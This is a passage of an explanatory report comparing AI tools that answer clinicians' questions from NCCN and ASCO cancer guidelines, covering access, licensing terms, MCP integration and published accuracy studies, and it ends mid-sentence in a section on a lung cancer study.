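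In *Quicker and Easier Access to ASCO Guidelines with ASCO Assistant*, Ahmed, a medical student and ASCO member, welcomed the tool but reported that it couldn't answer a question about the accuracy of PET scans compared with MRI. Either ASCO's guidelines don't cover that comparison, in which case the assistant worked as intended, or its search missed the passage. The user sees the same refusal in both cases, so a refusal doesn't prove that the guideline has no answer, and it is a reason to look through the guideline's contents.

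The assistant is also only as current as ASCO's guidelines. Hudis said that ASCO publishes updates irregularly, as needed, and that limited staff time restricts how many it can produce. *ASCO Guidelines Coming to Doximity Ask* (Blau, 2026) describes ASCO's "living guidelines," which are updated faster because standing panels review them on a regular schedule in areas where the evidence changes quickly. For a question about a drug approved last month, NCCN is usually the better choice, because its panels hold interim meetings when the FDA approves a drug.

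ASCO offers the assistant free to its members, so the real cost is the membership. ASCO's *Member Benefits* lists these dues, with figures from 2024:

| Member | Yearly dues |
|---|---|
| Physician, scientist or researcher | $695 |
| Early-career or retired | $348 |
| Affiliated health professional | $174 |
| Member in an upper-middle-income country | $104 |
| Trainee, emeritus, or member in a low- or lower-middle-income country | $0 |

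A US oncologist who already belongs to ASCO pays nothing extra for its assistant, but joining only to use it would cost $695 a year, which is hard to justify for a tool that covers no NCCN guidelines. In India, which the World Bank has long classed as lower-middle-income, an oncologist can join ASCO and use its assistant for free, but gets only two free sessions a month from NCCN. ASCO's pricing is therefore better than NCCN's for many clinicians in poorer countries, as long as ASCO has a guideline on their question. Patients can't rely on getting access to ASCO's assistant this way, because membership is for people who work in cancer care.

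### OpenEvidence and its licenses

OpenEvidence searches a much larger collection. The ASCO Post lists partnerships with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA journals, a Mayo Clinic program and several medical societies, including the American Diabetes Association. In November 2025, NCCN licensed OpenEvidence to add the NCCN Guidelines and related articles from NCCN's journal.

OpenEvidence began including the guidelines in its answers in April 2026. According to the company, its model finds the NCCN flowchart most relevant to a question and presents it with journal evidence, citations and a link to NCCN's website. The company also reports that NCCN put the oncology content through its own quality assurance process. That is more outside checking than most medical AI products get, but the announcement includes no results, such as an error rate, and doesn't state how many questions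 were tested or how reviewers handled any mistakes they found.

It is also unclear how much such a review can establish. NCCN's staff could check OpenEvidence's conversion of a flowchart and a sample of answers, but not an answer the model would write months later for a patient with an unusual combination of test results. A good review before release makes errors less common, but a doctor who gets such an answer still has to check it against the flowchart.

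OpenEvidence added ASCO's guidelines in May 2026, including their figures and flowcharts. It reports that its own team did the evaluation this time. Because the company had an interest in a good result, this check is weaker evidence than NCCN's. Travis Zack, its chief medical officer, acknowledged the main technical problem, which is that decision trees are hard for language models to interpret, though clinicians read them naturally. This fits what Kilic and colleagues found when they tested software that rebuilds flowcharts from documents. OpenEvidence says its model interprets NCCN's charts much as a physician would, but its announcement contains no test of that ability.

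Doctors in small practices may gain the most from a tool like this. Samyukta Mullangi, an oncologist who is also a vice president at OpenEvidence, says a community oncologist is often the only one in the building and has to cover every type of tumor. She says the integration saves her time she used to spend tracing decision trees by hand. She works for the company, but the problem she describes is real, and ASCO cites it as a reason for its own assistant.

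OpenEvidence aims its service at clinicians and describes the NCCN integration as being for oncologists across the United States. It says its voice feature is free for all users, but neither announcement about the guidelines gives a general price. In February 2026, Blau announced an agreement that also licenses ASCO's guidelines to Doximity Ask, another AI tool for clinicians. Doximity combines AI with checks by physicians. ASCO's guidelines are therefore available through at least two companies' products as well as ASCO's own.

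### One source or several

When a tool uses a single source, users know whose advice they are getting. If NCCN's chat gives a treatment as an option, either an NCCN panel recommends it for that patient or the chat has made a mistake, and the user can find out which by opening one document. When an answer draws on several sources, a statement in it may come from a guideline, a trial, a review article or the model's attempt to combine them. Checking it can mean opening four or five sources that don't agree.

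A mixed tool can mislead even when every fact it gives is correct. For example, the kidney cancer panel dropped the combination of axitinib and avelumab in 2026, but the main trial of that combination is still in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one of OpenEvidence's sources. A mixed tool could find the trial and accurately report that the combination did well in a large randomized study. A doctor reading quickly might conclude that it's still an NCCN option. A tool that searches only the current guideline wouldn't find that article.

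Mixing guidelines can also make their grades confusing, because other organizations grade evidence and recommendations on their own scales. A tool that shows NCCN's and ASCO's recommendations separately lets the doctor see where the two panels disagree. If the tool merges them into one sentence, it hides the disagreement and may attach one panel's grade to the other's recommendation.

On the other hand, many good questions have no answer in a guideline, such as those about rare situations that panels leave out. A mixed tool can look for small studies and case reports on these. The evidence may be weak, but the doctor still has to choose a treatment. A mixed tool can also help when a cancer drug raises the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes, because the diabetes guidelines may matter as much as the cancer guideline.

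At NCCN's summit, Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, made a related criticism of AI tools in radiology. Stearns reports her saying that radiologists already recognize the obvious cases and need help with the uncertain ones, where AI still struggled. Similarly, an oncologist who sees breast cancer every day may not need a chat to look up the standard treatment. But a general oncologist who covers every tumor type will regularly see cancers that are unfamiliar to them but routine for a specialist, and a guideline-only tool is useful in those cases.

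Hudis sees a use for both kinds of tool. When The ASCO Post asked about expanding the assistant, he said that other AI tools already searched a wider range of information and that the assistant's key advantage was that it used only ASCO's guidelines. He didn't rule out adding equally qualified sources later.

For most clinical questions, the single-source tool should come first. It can show whether the guideline includes a treatment, for which patients and with what label. A mixed tool is better for follow-up questions, such as how large the benefit was in the trial or what to do when the guideline doesn't cover the patient. Using the tools in that order makes it harder to mistake a trial result for a recommendation.

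### Connecting other software through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI applications to get data from outside software and use its functions. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The AI application passes this list to its language model. To get information, the model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The application then sends the request to the server, which returns the result.

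An unofficial server for the NCCN Guidelines has only three tools, which makes it easy to follow. Its developer, gscfwid, in *NCCN Guidelines MCP Server*, suggests asking it about the initial chemotherapy for triple-negative breast cancer, a type that lacks three common drug targets. The model first calls `get_index` and receives a list of NCCN's guidelines. It finds the breast cancer guideline and calls `download_pdf` with the file's address. The server logs in to NCCN's website with the user's name and password and saves the PDF. The model can then make a request like this one, with page numbers chosen only for illustration:

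| Part of the exchange | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool requested | `extract_content` |
| Input: `pdf_path` | the saved breast cancer guideline |
| Input: `pages` | 20-22 |
| Reply | the text of those three pages |

The model processes the reply, then either requests more pages or writes its answer. MCP controls how the request and reply are sent, but it doesn't check whether the model chose the right pages or interpreted them correctly.

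gscfwid says the server avoids retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for the search-and-answer method described earlier, and is more reliable as a result. It does avoid cutting the guideline into small passages and ranking them by similarity. But the model still has to pick the relevant pages, and a wrong choice has the same effect as a bad search. The server also tries to preserve the page layout when it extracts text, which should keep related words near each other. It can't be expected to recover every arrow from that text. gscfwid gives no accuracy test, so the claim of greater reliability has no evidence behind it.

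The server also has practical drawbacks. It keeps its list of guidelines for seven days, so it could miss a change to the list during that time. Some applications may warn that the PDFs are too long for the model. The user also has to put an NCCN password into the application's settings, where other people with access to the computer may be able to read it.

NCCN offers software makers a set of MCP tools that give AI applications an authorized way to request content from its guidelines, without using a doctor's personal login to collect PDFs. For example, a hospital's record system could include a chat that requests NCCN content while the doctor has the patient's file open.

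This could also simplify NCCN's existing business with software companies. NCCN's *Health Information Technology Licenses* lists dozens of licensees as of May 2025, including the record-system companies Epic and Oracle and the insurers Aetna, Cigna and Humana. NCCN notifies these companies of updates so that the content in their products matches its website. A company that keeps its own copy has to update it after every notice, and the copy is out of date until it does. An application that requests the content for each question can use NCCN's current version if NCCN updates its server promptly and the application doesn't store old replies.

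If the official tools draw on the Navigator's structured data, they could also return a recommendation together with the path that leads to it, which is very hard to do from a PDF. A company considering the tool set should ask NCCN whether it returns whole paths, footnotes and labels, or only text, and should then test its own product.

### What the terms allow

The unofficial server conflicts with NCCN's license agreement, which bars users from putting NCCN content into any AI software without NCCN's written consent. The agreement also bars them from copying, scraping or processing the content. NCCN can change these terms at any time and may have done so when it released the chat, but anyone planning such a use should assume the ban still applies until they have read the current version.

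Besides MCP servers, the ban covers a doctor who uploads a guideline PDF to a general chatbot and a patient who pastes in a page to get a simpler explanation, because both are using NCCN content as an input to AI software. Many people probably do this without knowing that the terms forbid it. The chat's own answers may also count as NCCN content, because the agreement's definition includes other content that NCCN provides. A doctor who wants to paste an answer into an AI program that writes medical notes should first ask whether the hospital has permission.

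A directory of MCP servers gives gscfwid's program an A for its "permissive license," but that license covers only the program's code. It doesn't give anyone the right to use the guidelines, which belong to NCCN.

The same clause also forbids using NCCN content in connection with testing AI software. Read literally, this could include comparing 200 chat answers with the flowcharts, which is the kind of independent test needed to judge the chat. NCCN would have little reason to object if a hospital checked the product before buying it, and the chat provides links so that users can check single answers. But a team that wants to publish its results should get written permission first. NCCN could help by stating that it welcomes such tests, even when the results are unflattering.

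NCCN also restricts links to its website. As of December 2024, it allowed organizations to link to its homepage for non-commercial purposes but required written consent for links to any other page. A company without an agreement therefore isn't allowed to link its users to the page that supports an answer. OpenEvidence's license includes links to NCCN's source documents, and these links are a good reason to prefer a licensed product.

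ASCO has similar rules. Its *Terms of Use* (2025) prohibits using AI tools to analyze or process its content, or uploading the content to such tools. The ban includes indirect use through third-party plugins and custom chatbots, so switching from NCCN's guidelines to ASCO's would not make an unofficial server acceptable.

### Whether NCCN's chat was the first

NCCN claims a "first" for its AI chat. Whether that is right depends on how narrowly one reads the claim.

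ASCO's AI assistant was answering only from ASCO's guidelines more than 18 months before NCCN's chat came out. OpenEvidence also used the NCCN Guidelines to answer questions before the chat did, and had included them with NCCN's approval since April 2026.

The claim does hold in a narrower form, since the chat appears to be the first that NCCN itself has offered to the public and that answers only from the NCCN Guidelines. This distinguishes it from OpenEvidence, which also uses other literature, and from ASCO, whose guidelines are separate documents by different panels. But a buyer can't judge accuracy from this. ASCO's longer experience may be worth more, since its users have had a year and a half to report mistakes.

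### Which option fits which need

The table compares the main options. "Checks" refers to the source content and any review before release, because none of these organizations can check every answer in advance.

| Option | Source | Access | Cost | Links | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator without the chat | NCCN Guidelines | Anyone with an account | Free | Opens the flowchart itself | NCCN's panels and staff |
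| NCCN's AI chat | NCCN Guidelines | Two sessions a month; more with an NPI | Free | To the place in the guideline | NCCN's panels and staff check the source |
| Plus AI | NCCN Guidelines | Subscribers | Current price from NCCN | To the place in the guideline | Same as the chat |
| ASCO Guidelines Assistant | ASCO guidelines | ASCO members | Included in dues of $0 to $695 (2024) | To the guideline, with the sentence highlighted | ASCO's panels check the source; users report errors |
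| OpenEvidence | NCCN and ASCO guidelines, journals and other sources | Clinicians, chiefly in the United States | Not in its guideline announcements | To the guidelines' owners and cited articles | NCCN reviewed its content; OpenEvidence reviewed ASCO's |
| Software with NCCN's MCP tools | NCCN content and anything the maker adds | Users of that software | Depends on the maker | Depends on the maker | NCCN supplies content; the maker must test answers |
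| Unofficial MCP server | NCCN PDFs | Conflicts with NCCN's terms | Free code | No link to the supporting node | No independent review |

NCCN's free chat is enough for occasional questions about standard treatment. US clinicians should register with an NPI to get the larger allowance. Plus AI makes sense for someone who regularly reaches that limit and has already compared the chat's answers with the flowcharts for the cancers they treat. A clinic should have one or two people try it before buying subscriptions for everyone.

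ASCO's assistant suits ASCO members and clinicians in countries where membership is free or cheap. It is also the easiest of these tools to check when a question depends on the wording of a recommendation. OpenEvidence is more useful when the guideline has no answer, when the doctor wants the trial results behind a recommendation, or when another disease complicates the choice of treatment.

NCCN's MCP tools are for hospitals and companies that want guideline content in software they already run and have staff to test the result. The unofficial server is a helpful demonstration of how MCP works, but it is a poor choice for patient care because it conflicts with NCCN's terms and no one has tested its accuracy.

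The Navigator without the chat is a good option for anyone who knows the patient's diagnosis and stage. Following the flowchart takes longer than reading an answer, but the user sees every branch on the way to the treatment. The flowchart is also free, even after the user has used the month's two chat sessions.

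## How accurate answers drawn from a guideline are

NCCN has published no error rate for its AI chat, so any estimate has to come from tests of similar systems. Researchers usually ask a model questions and measure concordance, the agreement between its recommendations and the guideline's for the same patient. Concordance is the right measure for a tool meant only to report a guideline, though concordant advice can still be wrong for an unusual patient.

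### Models that answer from memory

*Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of ChatGPT against NCCN's recommendations. The researchers wrote 26 short descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancers and asked about each in four wordings, for 104 questions. The model, GPT-3.5, answered from its training alone. Its training data ended in September 2021, so the researchers compared its answers with the 2021 guidelines. Three oncologists scored each answer, and the majority view decided the score.

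ChatGPT recommended treatment in 102 of its 104 answers, and all 102 included at least one option from the guideline. However, 35 of the 102 (34.3%) also included a treatment that didn't agree with the guideline. In 13 of the 104 answers (12.5%), ChatGPT suggested a treatment that wasn't part of any recommended treatment, which the researchers counted as a hallucination. The scoring was fairly lenient, since an answer didn't have to list every option.

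ChatGPT's answers varied with the wording of the question. When the question included "according to NCCN," 5 of 26 answers contained a treatment that disagreed with the guideline, compared with 11 of 26 when the wording was "How do you treat." Only 9 of the 26 descriptions got identical scores in all four wordings. All three oncologists agreed on only 61.9% of the scores, and they often disagreed because the answer didn't make clear which treatments should be combined.

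Models have improved a lot since then. In *Benchmark-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT and Gemini in Radiation Oncology*, ChatGPT answered 66 of 70 multiple-choice questions correctly and Gemini answered 68. But multiple-choice questions list the possible answers, whereas a doctor's question about a guideline requires the model to find the right branch itself.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that harder task in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. They turned NCCN guidelines for 69 cancer types into 1,586 questions, each set at one decision point, and had nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 answer them from memory. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 37.2% fully right, and GPT-5.5 got 30.2%. All nine failed to solve the same 35.7% of the questions.

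These scores don't mean that models have got worse since 2023, because ChatGPT got credit then for naming any NCCN option, whereas Zhang and colleagues often required the model to choose between two permitted options based on the patient's details. In 348 questions, a necessary fact was missing, and the right response was to ask for it. A program scored the answers by matching words, so a good answer in unusual words could lose credit, although two oncologists who checked a sample mostly agreed with the scoring. Even allowing for some strictness in the scoring, current models clearly can't report the NCCN flowcharts reliably from memory.

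### What changes when the model has the guideline

Vollmer and colleagues wrote 50 questions on the German mouth cancer guideline. Of these, 22 asked for facts, 17 for the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, and 11 for a clinical decision or advice on a described patient. Five models answered every question with and without passages retrieved from the guideline. Each model was compared with itself, so a strong model couldn't make retrieval look better than it was.

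Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the answers with reference answers taken from the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and marked any answer that contained an invented detail or contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge. It wasn't told which model had written an answer, or whether that model had access to the guideline.

| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucination without | Hallucination with |
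|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |

With the guideline, the share of answers containing hallucinations fell from 42% to 4% across the five models, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points. The three weaker models gained the most. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance, but both had started above 4, with little room to improve. The best and worst models ended up only 0.14 points apart. So for questions like these, NCCN's not naming its model matters less than it would if the chatbot answered from memory.

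Each model answered only 50 questions, so DeepSeek's 2% is one answer, and the overall 4% is 10 answers out of 250. But hallucination also fell on new questions. It dropped from 32% to 1% on 25 more questions from the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a jaw disease.

Retrieval also cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, and a shorter answer has fewer opportunities for error. When the team adjusted for length, the gain in accuracy shrank to 0.48 points.

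Earlier tests had similar results. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, asked 130 questions on 13 American neurology guidelines, four times each. When GPT-4o could search the guidelines, its correct answers rose from 60% to 87% and its seriously wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, used 85 questions on two German guidelines for stroke and narrowed neck arteries. GPT-4o-mini's correct answers rose from 20.0% to 57.6% when it could search the guidelines. The best system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got only 70.6% of answers right and 10.6% wrong, and the rest were incomplete or slightly inaccurate.

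Retrieval doesn't always make answers more accurate. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a test of three models on antibiotics for preventing heart infections. Retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and left the third about the same. A strong model may already give the standard answer without retrieval, and a poorly chosen passage can lead it away from that answer.

### Problems with the human ratings

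Vollmer and colleagues had meant to rely on human experts. In the first round, in late 2025, three surgeons scored 900 answers from six systems. The system with access to the guideline, a version of ChatGPT with the PDF uploaded, had the highest accuracy score (3.80), but the surgeons found hallucinations in 7.3% of its answers. This was a higher rate than for Qwen (5.3%), DeepSeek (4.0%) or Mistral (1.3%), none of which had the guideline.

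The surgeons' ratings don't establish that retrieval made hallucination worse. The AI judge later found hallucinations in 36% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, so the surgeons either missed many hallucinations or applied a much looser standard. The ChatGPT version cited the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, often with chapter and recommendation numbers, which may have given the surgeons more to check and so more errors to find. It may also have sometimes misread what it retrieved, as the team suggests.

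The surgeons weren't supposed to know which answers came from a system with the guideline, but the citations revealed it. For the second round, the team removed the citations and asked the surgeons to guess which answers came from such a system. They were right 98.5% of the time, against 50% by chance, probably because they recognized these answers from their content. They also gave the uploaded-PDF system 4.78 in this round, almost a point more than in the first. An expert who expects answers based on the guideline to be better may score them higher without noticing.

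The researchers therefore give most weight to figures that a program can calculate from the system's logs. The search put the right passage among its first five results for 92% of the questions. With retrieval, 51% to 89% of citations, depending on the model, could be traced to the passages the model had received. The researchers give less weight to the AI judge's yes-or-no verdict on hallucination, and the least to its accuracy scores and the surgeons' ratings. They add that the judge's close agreement with the surgeons doesn't prove much, because the judge may share their bias.

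This ranking is fair, but the log figures can't establish that an answer is right. They show only that the right text reached the model and that its citations point to real sources. The fall from 42% to 4% depends on one AI judge, but it is believable because it is so large, appears in all five models and recurred with new questions. The 4% figure itself is much less certain.

### Where the remaining errors come from

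Most of the remaining errors seem to start with the search. Vach and colleagues traced 80% of the wrong answers in their test to this step. In some cases the system had mixed up passages about two different neck artery operations, and in others a table had become unreadable when the software extracted it. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, its accuracy score rose from 4.44 to an almost perfect 4.96, and it hallucinated in none of its answers.

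In the surgeons' first round, the ChatGPT version with the guideline scored lower on hard questions (3.54) than on easy ones (4.46). The models without the guideline scored between 2.54 and 2.98 on the hard questions, so its advantage was smaller there than on the easy ones. One reason the team classed a question as harder was that a full answer needed several sections of the guideline, and a search that returns five passages can easily miss one of them.

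Other tests found different effects of question difficulty. Seth and Beheshti (2026), in *CRISS*, built a chatbot for cancer registrars, who code each patient's disease for official records, and found that retrieval helped more as questions got harder. Hard questions about coding may depend on one obscure rule that is easy to use once the search has found it. AJMC, a US journal on managed care, reported a test in which AI models missed easy items as often as hard ones, so an easy question doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

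Questions that describe a patient are more likely to get wrong answers than questions about a rule. In the neurology test, GPT-4o with the guidelines got 92% of the general questions right and 82% of those built around a patient. Masanneck and colleagues think the search is less precise for patient questions because a patient's story shares fewer words with the guideline. GPT-4o also sometimes left out important details, such as that a recommended treatment was off-label (not approved by regulators for that use). An NCCN answer that leaves out a category 2B label would have the same kind of fault.

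A study of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer, shows that a model can have the right passage and still misread it. Tung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, wrote 44 fictional cases and compared a retrieval system with five junior clinicians. The system used one European and one American guideline, answered each case five times, and was right in 95.5% of its 220 answers. The clinicians were right 62.3% of the time from memory and 74.1% of the time when they could look things up.

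The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage. When the clinicians could consult sources, they took an average of 28 seconds per case, only 5 seconds longer than without them, so they can hardly have studied the 239-page European guideline. An answer also counted as correct if it agreed with either guideline. It is fair to conclude that the system was much better than junior doctors working in a hurry, as many of them have to.

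All ten of the system's wrong answers came from two cases, which it got wrong all five times. One patient was 55 and had a PSA of 2.8. The retrieved passage gave 3.0 as the usual threshold and advised repeating the test if the result was "moderately elevated." The model treated 2.8 as moderately elevated and recommended a repeat test that the patient didn't need. The other patient was 72 and had strong risk factors. A fixed rule in the software, meant to exclude men with a short life expectancy, excluded him from screening before the model used the guideline.

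### Tests of ASCO's assistant and OpenEvidence

ASCO's assistant gave few fully correct answers in the one published comparison on cancer guidelines covered here. Kumar, Najpande and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SentryLine* with questions on ASCO's breast and prostate cancer guidelines. The assistant was fully correct on 20.0% of factual questions, 10.0% of those requiring reasoning, 13.3% of those mentioning an outdated recommendation, and 8.3% of those written for patients. The team's own system, also called SentryLine, scored between 56.4% and 77.1% on the same four types.

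There are good reasons to doubt the assistant's scores. The researchers had built the rival system. An AI model drafted the reference answers, two clinicians accepted or corrected them, and another AI model scored the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro with no guideline was fully correct on 35% to 57% of each type of question, far above ASCO's assistant, which also uses Gemini models and can search the guidelines. A likely explanation is that the assistant gives short, cautious answers and the test rewarded long, complete ones. The paper doesn't report how many of the assistant's answers were wrong and how many were only incomplete.

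The other systems' scores imply 39 factual questions, but the 20.0% figure for ASCO's assistant would then mean 7.8 answers, which isn't a whole number. The team may have scored the assistant on only some of the questions. The result is a reason to test the assistant properly, but it is weak evidence of how often the assistant is wrong.

Anyone using a chat has reason to be more careful with answers to follow-up questions. With Gemini, SentryLine was fully correct on 82.9% of opening questions, but only 50.5% of first follow-ups and 63.8% of second follow-ups. Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions in the middle of the conversations. That may be right, but a model also builds on its earlier answers, including any mistakes in them.

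The most relevant test of OpenEvidence took place before it had the NCCN Guidelines. Dukes, Yost and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation outperforms baseline and literature-only configurations in gynecologic oncology*, gave 50 cases to three systems in late 2025. Three specialists scored the answers from −1 to +1, adding points for agreement with the guideline and subtracting them for hallucination. GPT-5 with retrieval from the NCCN Guidelines averaged 0.83, OpenEvidence 0.70 and GPT-5 alone 0.65. The difference between OpenEvidence and GPT-5 alone could be due to chance. Searching the medical literature apparently did not make up for lacking the guideline.

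This is the published work most similar to NCCN's chat, because it combined a strong recent model with the same guidelines. But the specialists agreed poorly when rating hallucination (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the ranking of the systems is more reliable than any error rate derived from the scores.

Broader tests of OpenEvidence have given conflicting results. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, who also wrote the study, rated about 88% of OpenEvidence's answers on common conditions as completely or almost entirely accurate. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a vendor's blog post, describes two larger studies from 2026. General models beat OpenEvidence in the first, which used exam questions, other test items and 100 real queries from doctors. OpenEvidence did better in the second, which used 620 queries from its own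 users. A tool may do best on the kinds of questions its users already ask, so a hospital should test it with questions from its own doctors.

### From one answer to twenty

A 4% error rate sounds low, but a doctor may ask many questions. If each answer has a 4% chance of containing a hallucination and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are free of them is 0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.44. The chance of at least one hallucination is therefore:

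1 − 0.96²⁰ = 0.56, or 56%

The 4% is an estimate based on ten hallucinations in 250 answers. The true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 7%, so the chance of at least one hallucination in 20 answers could be anywhere from 36% to 78%.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent of each other. In the PSA study, every error came from the same two cases, and repeating the question never corrected them. In the first round of the German study, differences between questions accounted for 70.9% of the variation in accuracy. Some questions were difficult for all the systems, probably because the guideline is unclear on those points or the answer is spread over several pages.

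Suppose, at the extreme, that a chat gets every question wrong on 4% of topics and none wrong on the rest. A doctor who asks 20 questions about one topic then has a 4% chance of getting any wrong answers, but in that case all 20 are wrong and support one another. The average is still 0.8 errors per 20 answers, the same as if errors were independent. Real systems are somewhere between these extremes, so 56% is probably too high for 20 questions about one patient, but it is closer to the truth for 20 questions about unrelated cancers.

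Asking the same question again is therefore a weak check, because the chat may repeat a mistake. If the two answers differ, though, at least one must be incomplete or wrong.

### What to expect from NCCN's chat

Giving chatbots access to the guideline greatly reduced invented statements across different models, languages and diseases. NCCN's chat should therefore be much more accurate about NCCN's recommendations than a general chatbot without that access.

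The 4% may not apply to NCCN's chat. Vollmer and colleagues had only one guideline to search, while NCCN's chat first has to pick the right one from a larger set. In most of these tests, the researchers also wrote their questions from the guideline, so the questions tended to use its vocabulary, whereas doctors use abbreviations and brand names and leave things out. On the other hand, NCCN has structured data that none of these teams had, and it may use a better model.

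Until someone tests the chat, the neurology results are a reasonable basis for planning. They suggest that about one in twelve simple look-ups, and nearly one in five questions about a described patient, will get an answer that is incomplete or wrong in some way. GPT-4o produced those results in 2024, and a current model may well do better. But NCCN's flowcharts are harder to work from than written neurology recommendations, so it would be unwise to count on a big improvement.

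### A test that would measure it

A proper test needs enough questions to detect a low error rate. With 300 answerable questions and a measured rate of 4%, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 7%. Another 100 questions should have no answer in the guidelines, or none without more information. The following mix would cover the errors that matter most:

| Type of question | Number | Error it can reveal |
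|---|---|---|
| Simple look-up | 60 | Wrong or invented option |
| Category of evidence or preference | 60 | Missing or changed label |
| Short patient description, in pairs that differ by one fact | 100 | Answer from the wrong branch |
| Recommendation changed in the past year | 40 | Outdated text |
| Comparison or follow-up question | 40 | Half of the answer missing, or an earlier error repeated |
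| Patient description without a deciding fact | 50 | Guessing instead of asking |
| Situation the guideline leaves out | 50 | Answer borrowed from a similar patient |

Practicing doctors should write the test questions without the guideline open, preferably from questions they have had in clinic. Pairs of questions that differ in only one detail are especially useful. For example, a pair might describe two men with BRCA2-mutated prostate cancer, one with many metastases and one with few. If the chat gives both men the same label for niraparib with abiraterone, it has missed the guideline's distinction between them. The team should also ask some questions in several wordings, because wording affected the answers so much in 2023.

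Two specialists in each cancer should write the reference answers separately, following the flowchart and recording the path, every option, its labels and any condition in a footnote. A third specialist would settle disagreements. They need to finish before anyone sees the chat's answers, which could influence them. Zhang and colleagues had two more oncologists check a sample of their reference answers. This check is worth copying because a mistake in the reference would cause a correct chat answer to be marked wrong.

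The team also has to judge each answer by the version of the guideline in force on the answer's date. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* did this for answers from December 2024 and August 2026. The team should also collect all the answers on one cancer before NCCN posts the next version.

Raters disagree when asked broad questions such as "Is this accurate?" They should instead record whether the answer gives a wrong option, omits a right one, changes a label or leaves out a condition, and whether the error could harm the patient. They should score the links separately. In the neurology test, GPT-4o invented at least one source in 14% of its answers even when it had access to the guidelines.

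It makes sense to include a general model without the guidelines and a group of doctors using the Navigator alone, because an error rate is easier to interpret when compared with those of the alternatives. The raters would have to judge all the answers without recognizing where they came from. In the German study, removing the citations wasn't enough to hide the source. A better method is to have an assistant reduce each answer to a plain list of treatments, conditions and labels, which the raters compare with the reference list. The raters should also guess the source of each list, so that readers can see whether the blinding worked.

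The team should ask every question three times, in new sessions, on different days and from different accounts. The review article *OpenEvidence* reports that the same question can give different results on that platform depending on the day, computer or account. Three runs of 400 questions would produce 1,200 answers, but the three answers to each question aren't independent tests, so the main result should be the error rate per question, with a separate figure for how often the three answers disagree. NCCN would have to cooperate, since 1,200 sessions far exceed the free allowance and its terms restrict such testing.

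A chat can score well on unanswerable questions by refusing too often, so the team should also count wrong refusals among the 300 answerable questions. If a patient description lacks a deciding fact, the best response names that fact. Zhang and colleagues found that two of their nine models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, went ahead three to five times as often as the other seven when they should have stopped. Users might not notice a shift like this if NCCN changed the model behind its chat, so someone should repeat at least the 100 unanswerable questions after every change of model.

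## Matching a patient to the right place in the guideline

A question about which patients should get a certain drug already identifies the relevant part of the guideline, but when a doctor describes a patient and asks for the next treatment, the chat has to find that part itself. To find the right branch of the flowchart, it must get the patient's stage, biomarkers, earlier treatment and fitness right. If it gets one of them wrong, it can quote the guideline accurately and still give advice meant for a different patient. This may be partly why GPT-4o, in the neurology test, made more mistakes on questions about patients than on general ones.

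### The facts a branch depends on

Doctors stage most solid tumors with three letters. T describes the size or reach of the main tumor, N the spread to nearby lymph nodes, and M the spread to distant organs. Each cancer has a table that converts the three into an overall stage, usually from I to IV. Biomarkers are measurable features of the tumor, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, that help doctors choose drugs. Doctors usually record a patient's fitness as an ECOG score, which runs from 0 for a fully active patient to 4 for one who can't get out of a bed or chair.

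*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) describes software that reviews proposed treatments for patients whose tumors have been genetically tested. It treats the cancer's stage, the ECOG score, earlier treatment and confirmation of the biomarker as critical, and refers the case to an oncologist if any of these is missing. It uses brain metastases and the tumor's level of the protein PD-L1 only to refine the judgment. This list is a sensible start, though no fixed list will work for every cancer.

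Even with all the facts about a patient, a model has to choose the right part of the guideline. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on NCCN decision points, including 136 questions in which the patient belonged in a different section of the same guideline. In one example, a woman with breast cancer develops brain metastases and needs the section on them. The best model got 14.0% of these questions right, and six of the nine got less than 3%. On another 110 questions, which required choosing a pathway first, the best score was 19.1%. The best score for choosing between options at a single node was 49.7%.

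These models answered without searching the guideline, so a chat that can search it should do better. But the chat still has to determine that the patient belongs in another section before it can search for that section.

### Tracing 121 lung cancer records

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole task on real patients. The team, from Microsoft and Stanford, turned the NCCN flowchart for non-small cell lung cancer into a list of numbered nodes. Thirteen oncologists then read 121 patient records and wrote down the path each patient had followed, ending at a treatment. The records averaged 54,755 characters, or about 9,000 words. Each took an oncologist 46.5 minutes on average, which cost nearly $390 at the team's rate of $500 an hour. The patients followed 82 distinct paths to 48 different treatments.

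The models had to answer in the same node numbers. The team had created these numbers, so the models presumably had the flowchart as well as the record. Unell and colleagues compared each model's path with the oncologist's in two ways:

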